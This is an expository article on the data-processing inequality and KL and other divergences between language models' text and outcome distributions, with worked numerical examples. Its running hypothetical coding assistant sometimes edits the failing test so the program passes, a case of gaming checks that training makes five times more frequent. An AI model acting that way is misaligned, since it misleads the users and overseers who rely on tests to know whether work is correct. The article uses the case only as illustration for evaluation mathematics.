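# The data-processing inequality and the grouping of language-model outputs into outcomes

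## Texts, outcomes and the divergence between two models

The data-processing inequality is a theorem of information theory which states that summarizing data from two probability distributions in the same way can never make the distributions differ more. It applies to language models because almost everyone who judges a model works from a summary of its outputs. The model produces texts, and a person, a test suite or another program assigns each text an outcome, such as "correct" or "refused", and counts the texts with each outcome. Developers who train a model further can then measure the change in its distribution over texts or in its distribution over outcomes, and the two numbers usually differ. Relating them requires precise definitions of a distribution over texts, an outcome, and the difference between two distributions.

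### From tokens to whole texts

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. The model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary from the prompt and any text generated so far. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one, called the *next-token distribution*. The program running the model samples a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and has the model compute a new distribution. It stops when it draws a special end symbol or reaches a length limit.

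Multiplying the probabilities of the successive draws gives the probability of the whole reply. For a prompt x and a reply y with tokens y₁ to yₙ:

> P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁) · P(end | x, y₁…yₙ)

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, treat a language model as a distribution over all finite strings and factor it in this way. Without the final factor, "Yes" would always be at least as probable as "Yes, but", because every text that begins with "Yes, but" also begins with "Yes". The probabilities of all texts would also add up to more than one.

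The distribution over texts is too large to list. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, counts roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The probability of any one text is easy to compute from a hundred next-token lists, but it is nearly always tiny. If each of a hundred tokens has probability .45, the whole reply has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. A tester who samples the same prompt all year should not expect to see that reply even once, which is a good practical reason for grouping texts into outcomes.

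The same trained network gives different distributions under different sampler settings. The softmax never returns zero, so under plain sampling every token stays possible at every step. Deployed systems often exclude the less probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold p, and both assign probability zero to the rest. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, reports a top-p threshold of 0.95, according to Aboulalaâ.

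Q is the *reference model*, the baseline for measuring change, and P is the *changed model*, after training, selection or anything else that alters it. Q and P also denote the models' distributions over texts, for one fixed prompt unless stated otherwise.

### Outcome maps, partitions and cells

An *outcome map* is a fixed rule that assigns every complete text to one outcome. A script that runs the code in a reply and records pass or fail is an outcome map. A keyword search for refusals is also an outcome map if it returns a result for every possible text, including texts that break off mid-sentence. A human grader who marks the same reply differently on different days is not an outcome map, because the grader is not applying a fixed rule.

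The map divides the set of all texts into groups. The division is a *partition*, and each group, all the texts that share an outcome, is a *cell*. Adding up the probabilities of the texts in a cell gives the probability of the outcome:

> P(outcome c) = sum of P(y) over all texts y in cell c

Doing this for every cell gives the outcome distribution. The evaluator chooses the cells, and another evaluator can choose different ones for the same model.

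One example will serve throughout. A user gives a coding assistant a program that fails a test and asks for a repair. The evaluator distinguishes four outcomes:

- A: a correct fix
- B: a partial fix
- C: a question back to the user
- D: an edit to the test, so that the program passes it

Q gives these outcomes probabilities .50, .30, .15 and .05, and P gives them .50, .20, .05 and .25. Correct fixes are equally frequent under both models, but edits to the test rise from one reply in twenty under Q to one in four under P.

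To keep the arithmetic small, suppose that each outcome has only two possible wordings, one terse and one chatty. Whatever the outcome, Q splits its probability equally between the two, and P puts 90% on the terse wording and 10% on the chatty one. The training has therefore changed what the assistant does and also how it talks. The result is eight texts in four cells:

| Cell | Wording | Q | P | P/Q | P ln(P/Q) |
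|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct fix | terse | .250 | .450 | 1.80 | +0.265 |
| A, correct fix | chatty | .250 | .050 | 0.20 | −0.080 |
| B, partial fix | terse | .150 | .180 | 1.20 | +0.033 |
| B, partial fix | chatty | .150 | .020 | 0.13 | −0.040 |
| C, question | terse | .075 | .045 | 0.60 | −0.023 |
| C, question | chatty | .075 | .005 | 0.07 | −0.014 |
| D, edits the test | terse | .025 | .225 | 9.00 | +0.494 |
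| D, edits the test | chatty | .025 | .025 | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| **Sum** | | 1.000 | 1.000 | | **0.634** |

### The Kullback–Leibler divergence

The fifth column holds the *likelihood ratio*, a text's probability under P divided by its probability under Q. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over texts drawn from P:

> D(P||Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(y)]

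S. Kullback and R. A. Leibler introduced the divergence to tell statistical populations apart, according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, which is still a good way to understand it. Someone who sees replies without knowing which model wrote them can treat each reply's log ratio as evidence for P over Q. The divergence is the average evidence per reply when P wrote the replies.

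The *token-level divergence* is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole token sequences. For the coding assistant, it is 0.634 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms, or 0.915 bits (one nat is 1.4427 bits). Terse edits to the test contribute 0.494 nats. Correct fixes have the same probability under both models, but they contribute a net 0.184 nats because they are worded very differently under P.

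Although several rows are negative, their total cannot be. Since ln r ≤ r − 1 for every positive r, the average under P of ln [Q(y)/P(y)] is at most the average under P of Q(y)/P(y) − 1. The latter is the total probability Q gives to the texts P can produce, minus one, so it is at most zero. Flipping the sign gives D(P||Q) ≥ 0, with equality only when the two distributions are the same.

Swapping P and Q changes the divergence. D(Q||P), which averages over texts from the reference model, is 0.717 nats, and the individual rows change far more than the total does. In D(P||Q), the ninefold rise in terse test edits contributes +0.494 and the fifteenfold fall in chatty questions contributes −0.014. In D(Q||P), the rise contributes −0.055 and the fall contributes +0.203. D(P||Q) therefore responds strongly to outcomes that are common in the changed model but were rare in the reference model, and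 only weakly to outcomes that the changed model has nearly stopped producing.

*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) states the usual convention that D(P||Q) = +∞ if P gives positive probability to anything to which Q gives none. If Q had never edited a test, D(P||Q) would have been infinite even if P did so only rarely. If P stopped asking questions altogether, the two rows for C would contribute zero to D(P||Q), but D(Q||P) would become infinite. With real models, infinite divergence comes mostly from truncation. If Q runs under top-p sampling and P can produce even one text that Q's truncation rules out, D(P||Q) is infinite, however similar the underlying networks are.

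Developers also commonly use this direction, D(P||Q), to limit how much a model changes during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a model towards replies that people rate highly and subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a multiple of D(P||Q), where P is the model in training and Q is the starting model.

Another measure, *total variation distance*, avoids both the asymmetry and the infinities. It is half the sum of |P(y) − Q(y)| over all texts y, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no text in common. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of texts. For the coding assistant it is .43, and the difference is largest for the set of terse replies for A, B and D, which has probability .855 under P and .425 under Q.

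### The chain rule over tokens

For the eight texts in the table, the divergence was a sum of eight terms. For a real model, the sum would run over every possible text. But models produce texts one token at a time, so the divergence can also be split into one term for each token position.

Both P(y) and Q(y) are products, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per token (the prompt is left out of the notation, and the end symbol counts as the last token):

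> ln [P(y) / Q(y)] = Σₜ ln [P(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) / Q(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

Now average both sides over texts drawn from P. The left side becomes D(P||Q). On the right, pick a position t and hold fixed the tokens before it, the *prefix*. Averaging over the token that comes next gives the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions after that prefix. What remains is to average over prefixes, each in proportion to how often P produces it:

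> D(P||Q) = average over y from P of Σₜ D( P(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) || Q(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

The texts can differ in length, because both models can be treated as repeating the end symbol forever once it appears, and tokens with probability 1 under both models add nothing to the divergence. Amini and colleagues take the identity from Malagutti and colleagues, whose proof in *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks* (2024) assumes that the average of −ln Q(y) under P is finite. This average is always finite when length is capped and there is no truncation in Q.

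A two-token example shows how the divergence between two models adds up token by token. Suppose every reply is "Yes" or "No" followed by a full stop or an exclamation mark. Model Q chooses each option with probability .5. Model P says "Yes" with probability .8, follows "Yes" with a full stop with probability .9, and punctuates "No" as Q does. The first token contributes .8 ln 1.6 + .2 ln .4 = 0.193 nats. The next-token divergence is .9 ln 1.8 + .1 ln .2 = 0.368 after "Yes" and zero after "No". Since P says "Yes" with probability .8, the second token contributes .8 × 0.368 = 0.294, and the total divergence of P from Q is 0.487. Summing directly over the four possible texts gives the same figure. Weighting the prefixes by Q's probabilities would give 0.377, which is not the divergence between the models in either direction.

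Because the divergence is weighted by P, differences in contexts that are rare under P add little to the total. If two models differ by 10 nats in their next token, but only after a phrase that appears in one in a million of P's replies, that difference adds 0.00001 nats.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) uses the same identity to connect two ways of setting up RLHF. A developer can treat the entire reply as one action and penalise its log ratio, or treat each token as an action and penalise the next-token divergence at every step. The expected penalty is the same either way, as long as later tokens are not discounted.

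The identity also gives a better way to estimate the divergence. Amini and colleagues point out that an exact sum over infinitely many strings isn't feasible for neural models, so researchers sample replies from P and average the log ratios. A single sample can be far off. A chatty correct fix from the coding assistant has a log ratio of −1.61, while the true divergence is +0.634. Their alternative computes the full next-token divergence at each step of a sampled text and adds up the results. This estimate has the same expected value and is never negative. They tested both methods on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, comparing a version that wrote film reviews with the same version after it was trained to write favourable ones. Both methods gave an estimate of 6.76. With one sampled review per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the plain average and 0.11 for the step-by-step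 sum.

Because the total is a sum over positions, it generally grows with the length of the text. The *mean per-token divergence* divides the total by the number of tokens. In the two-token case, the total was 0.487 and the mean is 0.244. The gap widens on longer texts. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) contains divergence estimates for over a thousand models on passages averaging 972 bytes. The estimate between Meta's Llama-3-8B and a close neighbour, Tess-2.0-Llama-3-8B, is 28.8 nats per passage, or 0.043 bits per byte. These estimates are approximations computed from a fixed set of passages, not from text sampled from either model, and they assume that both models lie close to the source of those passages. Both figures describe the same pair of models on the same passages, but the first alone could suggest that the models are far apart, and the second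 alone that they are nearly identical.

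## Why grouping texts cannot increase the divergence

The 0.184 nats that correct fixes contribute to the coding assistant's token-level divergence come entirely from wording, so they disappear for an evaluator who only counts outcomes. The *outcome-level divergence*, which is the KL divergence between the two outcome distributions, is

> .50 ln(.50/.50) + .20 ln(.20/.30) + .05 ln(.05/.15) + .25 ln(.25/.05) = 0.266 nats

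compared with 0.634 nats for whole texts. By the data-processing inequality, the outcome-level figure can never exceed the token-level one, whichever models and whichever outcome map the evaluator picks. With P(c) and Q(c) for the probabilities of cell c:

> Σ over cells c of P(c) ln [P(c) / Q(c)] ≤ Σ over texts y of P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(y)]

### A proof one cell at a time

Take a single cell. Its texts have probabilities p₁ to pₙ under P, adding up to p, and q₁ to qₙ under Q, adding up to q. The *log-sum inequality*, which Csiszár and Shields (2004), in *Information Theory and Statistics*, give for any non-negative numbers, is

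> Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) ≥ p ln(p/q)

with equality only when the ratio pᵢ/qᵢ is the same for every text in the cell. The conventions for zeros are those of the KL divergence.

The inequality Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) ≥ p ln(p/q) follows from ln r ≤ r − 1, the fact that also makes the KL divergence non-negative. Subtracting the left side from the right and collecting the logarithms gives Σ pᵢ ln[(p qᵢ)/(q pᵢ)]. Each logarithm is at most its argument minus one, so the sum is at most Σ (p qᵢ/q − pᵢ). Since the qᵢ add up to q and the pᵢ add up to p, this bound equals p − p = 0. The right side is therefore no larger than the left.

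The left side is what the cell's texts contribute to the token-level divergence, and the right side is what the cell contributes to the outcome-level divergence. Adding up over all the cells proves the data-processing inequality. For the coding assistant:

| Cell | Sum over its texts | Term for the whole cell | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct fix | 0.184 | 0.000 | 0.184 |
| B, partial fix | −0.007 | −0.081 | 0.074 |
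| C, question | −0.037 | −0.055 | 0.018 |
| D, edits the test | 0.494 | 0.402 | 0.092 |
| **Sum** | **0.634** | **0.266** | **0.368** |

### What the difference consists of

The chain rule gives a second proof, and this one also identifies the last column. Earlier it split a text into successive tokens. It can equally well split a text into its outcome and its wording given that outcome. Write P(y|c) = P(y)/P(c) for the probability of text y among P's texts in cell c. Then P(y) = P(c) · P(y|c), the same holds for Q, and the log ratio of the text is a sum of two parts:

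> ln [P(y)/Q(y)] = ln [P(c)/Q(c)] + ln [P(y|c)/Q(y|c)]

Averaging over texts drawn from P gives an exact identity:

> token-level divergence = outcome-level divergence + Σ over cells c of P(c) · D( P(·|c) || Q(·|c) )

The final sum is the *within-cell remainder*. Each term is a KL divergence multiplied by a probability, so none can be negative, and the inequality follows at once. (The remainder is zero when both models divide every cell among its texts in the same proportions.)

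In every cell of the example, P splits its replies 90/10 between terse and chatty, and Q splits them 50/50. Each cell therefore has an internal divergence of .9 ln 1.8 + .1 ln .2 = 0.368 nats, and so the average is also 0.368. Adding the 0.266 nats that remain after grouping gives the full divergence of 0.634. More than half of the divergence produced by training is therefore a change of wording within the evaluator's four categories. That change is harmless in this example, but it may not be in others, and the identity gives only its size.

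### Telling the two models apart

Grouping observations discards information, so it should not make P and Q easier to distinguish under any measure of divergence. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012) recall this argument in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*. It gives a reason to expect the inequality before working through the algebra.

A fair coin decides whether P or Q will answer, and a guesser has to name the model. A guesser who reads the reply does best by picking whichever model gives that text the higher probability, which means guessing P for the terse replies in A, B and D and Q for the rest. This is right 85.5% of the time when P wrote the reply and 57.5% of the time when Q did, or 71.5% overall. A guesser who learns only the outcome does best by guessing P after an edit to the test and Q otherwise, and is right 60% of the time. Reading the text can never lower the best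 success rate, because the guesser can always work out the outcome from the text and guess from that. This proves that grouping cannot increase the total variation distance, since the best success rate is one half plus half that distance. The distance is .43 for texts and .20 for outcomes.

The KL divergence matters when the guesser sees many replies from the same model, because the expected evidence after n replies from P is n times the divergence. Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to ln 100, or 4.6 nats. The expected evidence exceeds 4.6 nats after 8 replies if the guesser sees the texts, and after 18 if the guesser sees only the outcomes.

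An observed change in outcomes also gives a lower bound on the change in texts. For the coding assistant, the outcomes alone show that the divergence between its text distributions is at least 0.266 nats, without any need for log-probabilities. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, use the inequality this way for models that learn mathematics from their own correct solutions. If a model solves a problem once in N attempts, raising its success probability to η requires a divergence on that problem of at least about η ln N − H(η), where H(η) = −η ln η − (1−η) ln(1−η). For η = 0.8, the exact lower bound is 0.19 nats when N is 2 and 1.73 nats when N is 16. They conclude that learning from solutions found only after many attempts requires larger and riskier updates.

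The arithmetic is correct, but the floor depends on treating 1/N as the model's true success rate. A model that solves a problem one time in eight will still fail 15 times in a row about 13% of the time, and the floor at that rate is 1.19.

### Graders that make mistakes, environments that react

The definition of an outcome map excluded human graders who mark the same reply differently on different days. The inequality still holds for such graders if each text has fixed probabilities of receiving each verdict and those probabilities don't depend on which model wrote the text.

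The chain rule can split the divergence between the two models' text-verdict pairs in two ways. If the text comes first, the total is the token-level divergence plus zero, because the grader treats a given text the same way whichever model wrote it. If the verdict comes first, the total is the divergence between the verdicts plus a remainder that cannot be negative. The two totals are equal, so the verdicts diverge no more than the texts. Van Erven and Harremoës use this argument. Arnon and colleagues obtain the same result from the log-sum inequality and include it among the basic facts for their work on token-by-token generation.

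Noise in the grading usually lowers the outcome-level divergence. If a grader randomly misses half of the edits to the test and records them as correct fixes, the divergence falls from 0.266 to 0.174 nats.

The inequality also holds when the grader makes mistakes. Rao and colleagues had human experts recheck mathematical solutions that an automatic verifier had passed. On problems where two attempts were enough to produce both a pass and a fail, the experts judged 28% of the passes to be false, compared with 49% on problems that needed five to eight attempts. Applied to that verifier's verdicts, the inequality limits how much the two models can differ in how often they pass the verifier, which may be quite different from how much they differ in how often they are correct.

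Many graders give scores instead of categories. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2018), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, handle scores between 0 and 1 by turning each score into a random pass or fail. A reply passes if a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is no greater than its score, so a model's chance of a pass is its average score. The data-processing inequality also covers random outcomes like this one, so the divergence between two models' pass-or-fail outcomes cannot exceed their token-level divergence. If the coding assistant gets 1 for a correct fix, ½ for a partial fix and 0 otherwise, its average score moves from .65 to .60, which gives a pass-or-fail divergence of 0.005 nats.

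The argument needs one more step for models that act as agents, because their transcripts also contain an environment's responses, such as command output, web pages or a simulated customer's replies. If the environment responds to the same history with the same probabilities whichever model is acting, its responses add nothing to the divergence. The divergence between whole transcripts is then the sum of the divergences at the model's own tokens, averaged over the histories that P and the environment produce together. An outcome such as "the customer got a refund" is a function of the transcript, so its divergence is at most this sum. This bound can fail if the environment changes between the two runs, for example because a website was updated.

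### Convexity and the other divergences

Nothing in the proof is special to the logarithm except the shape of its curve. Choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and define

> D_f(P||Q) = Σ Q(y) f( P(y)/Q(y) )

This is an *f-divergence*. It is the KL divergence when f(x) = x ln x, the total variation distance when f(x) = ½|x − 1|, and the chi-squared divergence when f(x) = (x − 1)².

The likelihood ratio of a whole cell, P(c)/Q(c), is the average of the ratios of its texts, weighted by Q. For a convex function, the value at an average is at most the average of the values (Jensen's inequality). So replacing the ratios in a cell with their average cannot increase the sum. In cell A, the two texts have ratios 1.8 and 0.2, which average to 1. The convex function x ln x is 1.058 at 1.8 and −0.322 at 0.2. These values average to 0.368, while the function's value at 1 is zero.

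*From f-divergence to quantum quasi-entropies and their use* (2009) proves the result for partitions and every continuous convex f. It also presents a theorem by Csiszár that characterises the f-divergences using the partition inequality as one of its axioms. *Uncertainty and entropies of classical channels* (2025) extends the proof to random maps.

An outcome map can group replies by something other than what an evaluator cares about, such as their opening tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, apply the inequality for total variation distance to prefixes. Cutting every reply off after a given number of tokens groups together all replies that begin with the same tokens, so the distance between two models' prefixes can never exceed the distance between their full replies.

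Rényi divergences form another family, with a parameter α called the order:

> D_α(P||Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ P(y)^α Q(y)^(1−α)

As α approaches 1 this becomes the KL divergence, and as α grows without limit it becomes the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio of any text. The sum inside the logarithm equals Σ Q(y) [P(y)/Q(y)]^α. For α above 1 the power function is convex, so grouping lowers the sum and with it the divergence. For α between 0 and 1 the function is concave and grouping raises the sum, but the factor 1/(α − 1) is negative and turns the increase into a decrease. Van Erven and Harremoës prove the inequality for every order from zero to infinity. The coding assistant's numbers are:

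| Divergence | Texts | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| KL, D(P\|\|Q) | 0.634 | 0.266 |
| KL, D(Q\|\|P) | 0.717 | 0.206 |
| Total variation | 0.430 | 0.200 |
| Chi-squared | 2.116 | 0.900 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 1.137 | 0.642 |
| Rényi, infinite order | 2.197 | 1.609 |

The inequality compares the divergence for texts with the divergence for outcomes taken in the same direction. Suppose there were only two possible texts, an edit to the test and anything else, and each was its own outcome. If their probabilities are .25 and .75 under P and .05 and .95 under Q, then D(P||Q) is 0.225 and D(Q||P) is 0.144. So an upper bound of 0.15 on D(Q||P) for texts does not imply the same bound on D(P||Q) for outcomes.

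### Conditions for applying the inequality

When the data-processing inequality appears to be violated, it is usually because someone has applied it to two numbers that it does not relate.

The evaluator has to use the same outcome map for both models. Suppose someone relaxes the grader between two evaluations, so that half of the partial fixes now count as correct. An unchanged model's outcome probabilities then go from .50, .30, .15 and .05 to .65, .15, .15 and .05. The measured divergence between outcomes is 0.067 nats, although the divergence between the model's text distributions is zero.

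The same error can occur under unchanged grading rules if the grader knows which model wrote each reply. A reviewer who is more lenient about edits to the test when they come from a trusted model is applying two different maps. Graders may react to anything in the text itself, including style, so the inequality still holds for a judge who favors terse replies, though the evaluation may be worse. The inequality can fail when grades depend on information outside the text, such as a file name, the response time or the date. Removing the labels and grading both models' replies in mixed order prevents most of these problems, including those caused by a grader whose standards drift during the week.

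Prompts and sampling settings must also be the same for both models and both measurements. Suppose a single token determines a reply's outcome. Q assigns probability .55 to "fix" and .45 to "edit", and P does the reverse, so the token-level divergence is only 0.02 nats. If the evaluator then runs both models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, Q always chooses "fix" and P always chooses "edit", and the outcome-level divergence is infinite. The correct comparison is with the token-level divergence under greedy decoding, which is also infinite.

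Two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even when they run the same model weights with the same settings. Li and colleagues describe how the fast software that generates text and the software that trains the model use different numerical methods, which produce small discrepancies that compound over a reply. The effect is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a rounding difference can change which subnetworks are used. In one example Li and colleagues give, a token has probability .9 in one program and .001 in the other. If a developer generates replies with one program and takes log-probabilities from the other, those log-probabilities describe a different distribution from the one that produced the replies.

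Probably the easiest mistake to make is confusing the whole-text divergence with the mean per token, because both are KL divergences in nats and papers often report the mean. A mean of 0.01 nats over 1,000 tokens is 10 nats in total, and only the total is an upper bound on the outcome-level divergence. If each of the coding assistant's replies were 100 tokens long, its mean per-token divergence would be 0.0063 nats, and its outcome-level divergence of 0.266 nats would be about 42 times that.

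*Features as Rewards* (2026) averages the divergence separately over tokens in supported and unsupported factual claims. This is a reasonable way to find where training changed a model, but neither average gives an upper bound on how much the model's outcomes have changed.

If a per-token cap on the divergence holds after every prefix that the changed model can reach, multiplying it by the maximum length gives a cap on the total. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) bounds the divergence by ε²/4 per token, and so by Tε²/4 for a text of T tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) analyses a mixture of two models that switches to the second model's next-token distribution wherever the two diverge by more than a threshold. It uses this per-token limit to derive a limit on the whole sequence.

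Multiplying the average divergence per token by the average reply length can give the wrong total divergence per reply. Suppose half of the replies have 10 tokens and no divergence, and half have 1,000 tokens with 0.01 nats each. The per-reply means average 0.005 nats per token, and the average length is 505 tokens. Their product is about 2.5 nats, half of the true average of 5 nats per reply.

The sum of next-token divergences limits the divergence between outcomes only if it is taken along text sampled from P. If a developer instead scores both models on a fixed set of passages, the sum misses any difference that appears only after prefixes missing from those passages, however often P writes such prefixes. For example, two models could score as identical on a file of reference solutions and still behave differently whenever a reply begins by opening the test file. *Mapping 1,000+ Language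 Models* uses fixed passages, so its estimates cannot serve as upper bounds on the divergence between outcomes.

Training with a KL penalty does not remove the need to measure the trained model's divergence. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) examines how open-source projects implement the penalty and finds that common versions do not update the model in the direction that would reduce the whole-text divergence. Some leave out the effect of each token on the divergences at later tokens. A developer using one of these versions may be training against a different quantity from the one they meant to penalize.

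### Models with different tokenizers

So far both models have used the same tokens. The program that splits text into tokens is the *tokenizer*, and two developers' tokenizers usually differ. One may encode "refused" as a single token while the other splits it into "ref" and "used". Even one model can often produce the same string, meaning the same visible characters, from more than one sequence of tokens.

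Converting token sequences into strings groups together all the sequences that spell the same string. For two models with a shared tokenizer, the divergence between strings is therefore at most the token-level divergence. If the grader assigns outcomes based only on the characters, the divergence between outcomes is in turn at most the divergence between strings.

The first of these comparisons, between distributions over token sequences, is useless when the models have different tokenizers. If two models always answer "refused", but one uses a single token and the other uses two, their distributions over token sequences don't overlap. Their total variation distance is 1 and their KL divergence is infinite, even though every user sees the same behaviour. It makes more sense to compare distributions over strings, but this is harder to compute. The probability of a string is the sum of the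 probabilities of all the token sequences that spell it, and the number of these sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the string.

### Pooling over prompts

An evaluation normally covers many prompts and reports one set of frequencies for all of them. If both models receive prompts from the same distribution, the divergence between their distributions over prompt-reply pairs is the average of the per-prompt token-level divergences. Reporting only the outcome groups together replies to different prompts that have the same outcome. The pooled outcome-level divergence is therefore at most the average of the per-prompt outcome-level divergences, which is at most the average of the token-level ones. Gerchinovitz and colleagues derive both inequalities for all f-divergences.

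Suppose the evaluation has one easy bug and one hard bug, each making up half of the runs. Q edits the test in 5% of its replies to each bug. P does so in 5% of its replies to the easy bug and 45% of its replies to the hard one. If we count only edits and non-edits, the divergence is zero on the easy bug and 0.688 nats on the hard one, an average of 0.344. When the two bugs are pooled, the edit rate is 5% for Q and 25% for P, and the divergence is 0.225 nats. If P had instead edited the test less often than Q on one bug and more often on the other, the pooled divergence could have been zero.

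The same example shows why the mix of prompts has to stay fixed. Running P on the hard bug alone raises its rate of edits from 25% to 45%, even though the model has not changed.

For Rényi divergences of order above 1, the pooled divergence can exceed the average over prompts, because these divergences lack the convexity that would prevent it. At infinite order, the hard bug has a divergence of ln 9 = 2.197 and the easy bug has zero, for an average of 1.099, but the pooled frequencies give ln 5 = 1.609. Van Erven and Harremoës prove a weaker property that holds at every order and implies that the pooled figure cannot exceed the largest per-prompt figure. A developer who monitors worst-case ratios should therefore compare the pooled figure with that of the worst prompt.

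### Distances that grow when texts are merged

Some familiar ways of comparing two lists of probabilities do not obey the inequality. For example, suppose four texts have probabilities P = (.3, .3, .2, .2) and Q = (.2, .2, .3, .3). The Euclidean distance between P and Q, the square root of the sum of squared differences, is √(4 × .01) = .20. Merging the first two texts into one outcome and the last two into another gives (.6, .4) and (.4, .6), and the distance rises to √(2 × .04), or about .28. The largest difference for any single item also rises, from .1 to .2.

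Merging loses no information that distinguishes these models, because both texts in each cell have the same likelihood ratio. The KL divergence stays at 0.081 nats and the total variation distance at 0.2. Euclidean distance goes up because squaring makes one difference of 0.2 count for more than two differences of 0.1.

The effect is very large with real texts. If each of the two outcomes has a million equally likely wordings, the Euclidean distance between the distributions over texts is 0.00028, a thousandth of the distance between the distributions over outcomes. A developer who kept the distance over texts small during training would have no assurance that the model's behaviour had changed little.

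Having the general form of a divergence does not guarantee the partition inequality either. Consider the family of divergences that replace the logarithm in the KL divergence with other functions, where each member has an associated function g. *Properties of a Generalized Divergence Related to Tsallis Relative Entropy* (2018) shows that a member obeys the inequality for all distributions and partitions exactly when g(x + y) ≥ g(x) + g(y). For the ordinary logarithm, g(x) = x, so the KL divergence meets this condition with equality.

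## When the bound is exact and when it is very loose

Grouping the coding assistant's outputs into four outcomes retains 0.266 of the 0.634 nats of divergence, or 42%. For a different changed model, the same four outcomes could retain all of the divergence or none of it. The share retained depends on the within-cell remainder, which is zero when the bound is exact and most of the total when the bound is loose.

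### The condition for equality

When the token-level divergence is finite, the outcome-level divergence equals it if and only if the likelihood ratio is constant within each cell. This condition doesn't apply to texts that neither model can produce, because their ratio is undefined.

To prove this, recall that the within-cell remainder is a sum of non-negative terms P(c) · D( P(·|c) || Q(·|c) ), so it is zero only if every term is. A cell that P never produces contributes nothing, and all its texts have a ratio of zero, which is constant. In any other cell, the term is zero only if P(y|c) = Q(y|c) for every text y. Written out, this is P(y)/P(c) = Q(y)/Q(c), which rearranges to

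> P(y)/Q(y) = P(c)/Q(c) for every text y in cell c

The right side does not depend on y, so the ratio is constant. Conversely, if every text in a cell has the ratio k, summing the texts' probabilities gives P(c) = k · Q(c). Both models then divide the cell's probability among its texts in the same proportions, so the cell's term is zero.

Requiring the divergence to be finite rules out cases where the two divergences are equal only because both are infinite. For example, if Q never edits the test and P sometimes does, both divergences are infinite, even if P words its correct fixes quite differently from Q.

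In every cell of the coding example, the terse wording has nine times the likelihood ratio of the chatty one, so the bound is not exact. If P had kept Q's even split between the two wordings, both would have had the same ratio within each cell (1 in A, 0.67 in B, 0.33 in C and 5 in D), and 0.266 nats would have been the whole divergence.

Statisticians call a summary *sufficient* for two distributions if, once the summary is known, the data have the same distribution under both. For example, suppose a coin with a chance of heads of either .5 or .6 is tossed 100 times. Any sequence with 58 heads has the likelihood ratio 1.2⁵⁸ × 0.8⁴², whatever the order, so the number of heads is sufficient. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) proves a similar result for experiments in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with random rewards. For a common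 class of reward distributions, it is enough to record how often the experimenter chose each option and the total reward from it. The paper credits the equality condition to Kullback and Leibler.

An outcome that is sufficient for P and Q keeps all the information that distinguishes them. Given the outcome, the two models have the same distribution over wordings, so someone who knows only the outcome could draw a wording from that distribution. The resulting text would have exactly the same distribution as the model's own reply, so any test that tells P from Q by their texts could work from the outcomes instead.

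Sufficiency depends on both the partition and the pair of models, but not on whether the outcomes are useful. Four outcomes that capture all of the change from one training run may miss most of the change from the next. The coarsest exact partition puts two texts in the same cell whenever they have the same likelihood ratio, a fact that *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) uses to compare generative models. All eight ratios in the coding example are different, so no grouping that merges any of those texts is exact. For real models, sorting texts by likelihood ratio requires log-probabilities from both models, and the cells may not correspond to anything a person would recognize as an outcome.

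For some other divergences, equality holds under more groupings. *Law invariant risk measures and information divergences* (2015) points out that a sufficient summary always gives equality, but that equality implies sufficiency only for some f-divergences, including the KL divergence and many others. Total variation distance is an exception, because equality requires only that no cell mixes texts with ratios above 1 and texts with ratios below 1. If an evaluator puts the terse replies for A, B and D in one cell and everything else in the other, the total variation distance stays at 0.43, while the KL divergence falls from 0.634 to 0.398 nats. According to Liese's *φ-Divergences, Sufficiency, Bayes Sufficiency, and Deficiency*, equality for a single strictly convex f establishes sufficiency for two distributions. Since x ln x is strictly convex, a grouping that preserves a finite KL divergence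 also preserves every other f-divergence.

### The smallest change that produces the same outcomes

The remainder is also the divergence of P from a third distribution. Let R take its cell probabilities from P and its texts within each cell from Q:

> R(y) = P(c) · Q(y|c), where c is the cell that contains y

We can sample from R by drawing an outcome with P's frequencies and then sampling replies from Q until one has that outcome. For the coding assistant, R's replies edit the test 25% of the time, as P's do, but only half of R's replies are terse, as with Q.

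Within each cell, P(y)/R(y) equals P(y|c)/Q(y|c), so D(P||R) is exactly the within-cell remainder. The ratio R(y)/Q(y) is P(c)/Q(c), so D(R||Q) is the outcome-level divergence. The identity from the previous section becomes

> D(P||Q) = D(P||R) + D(R||Q)

or 0.634 = 0.368 + 0.266 for the coding assistant.

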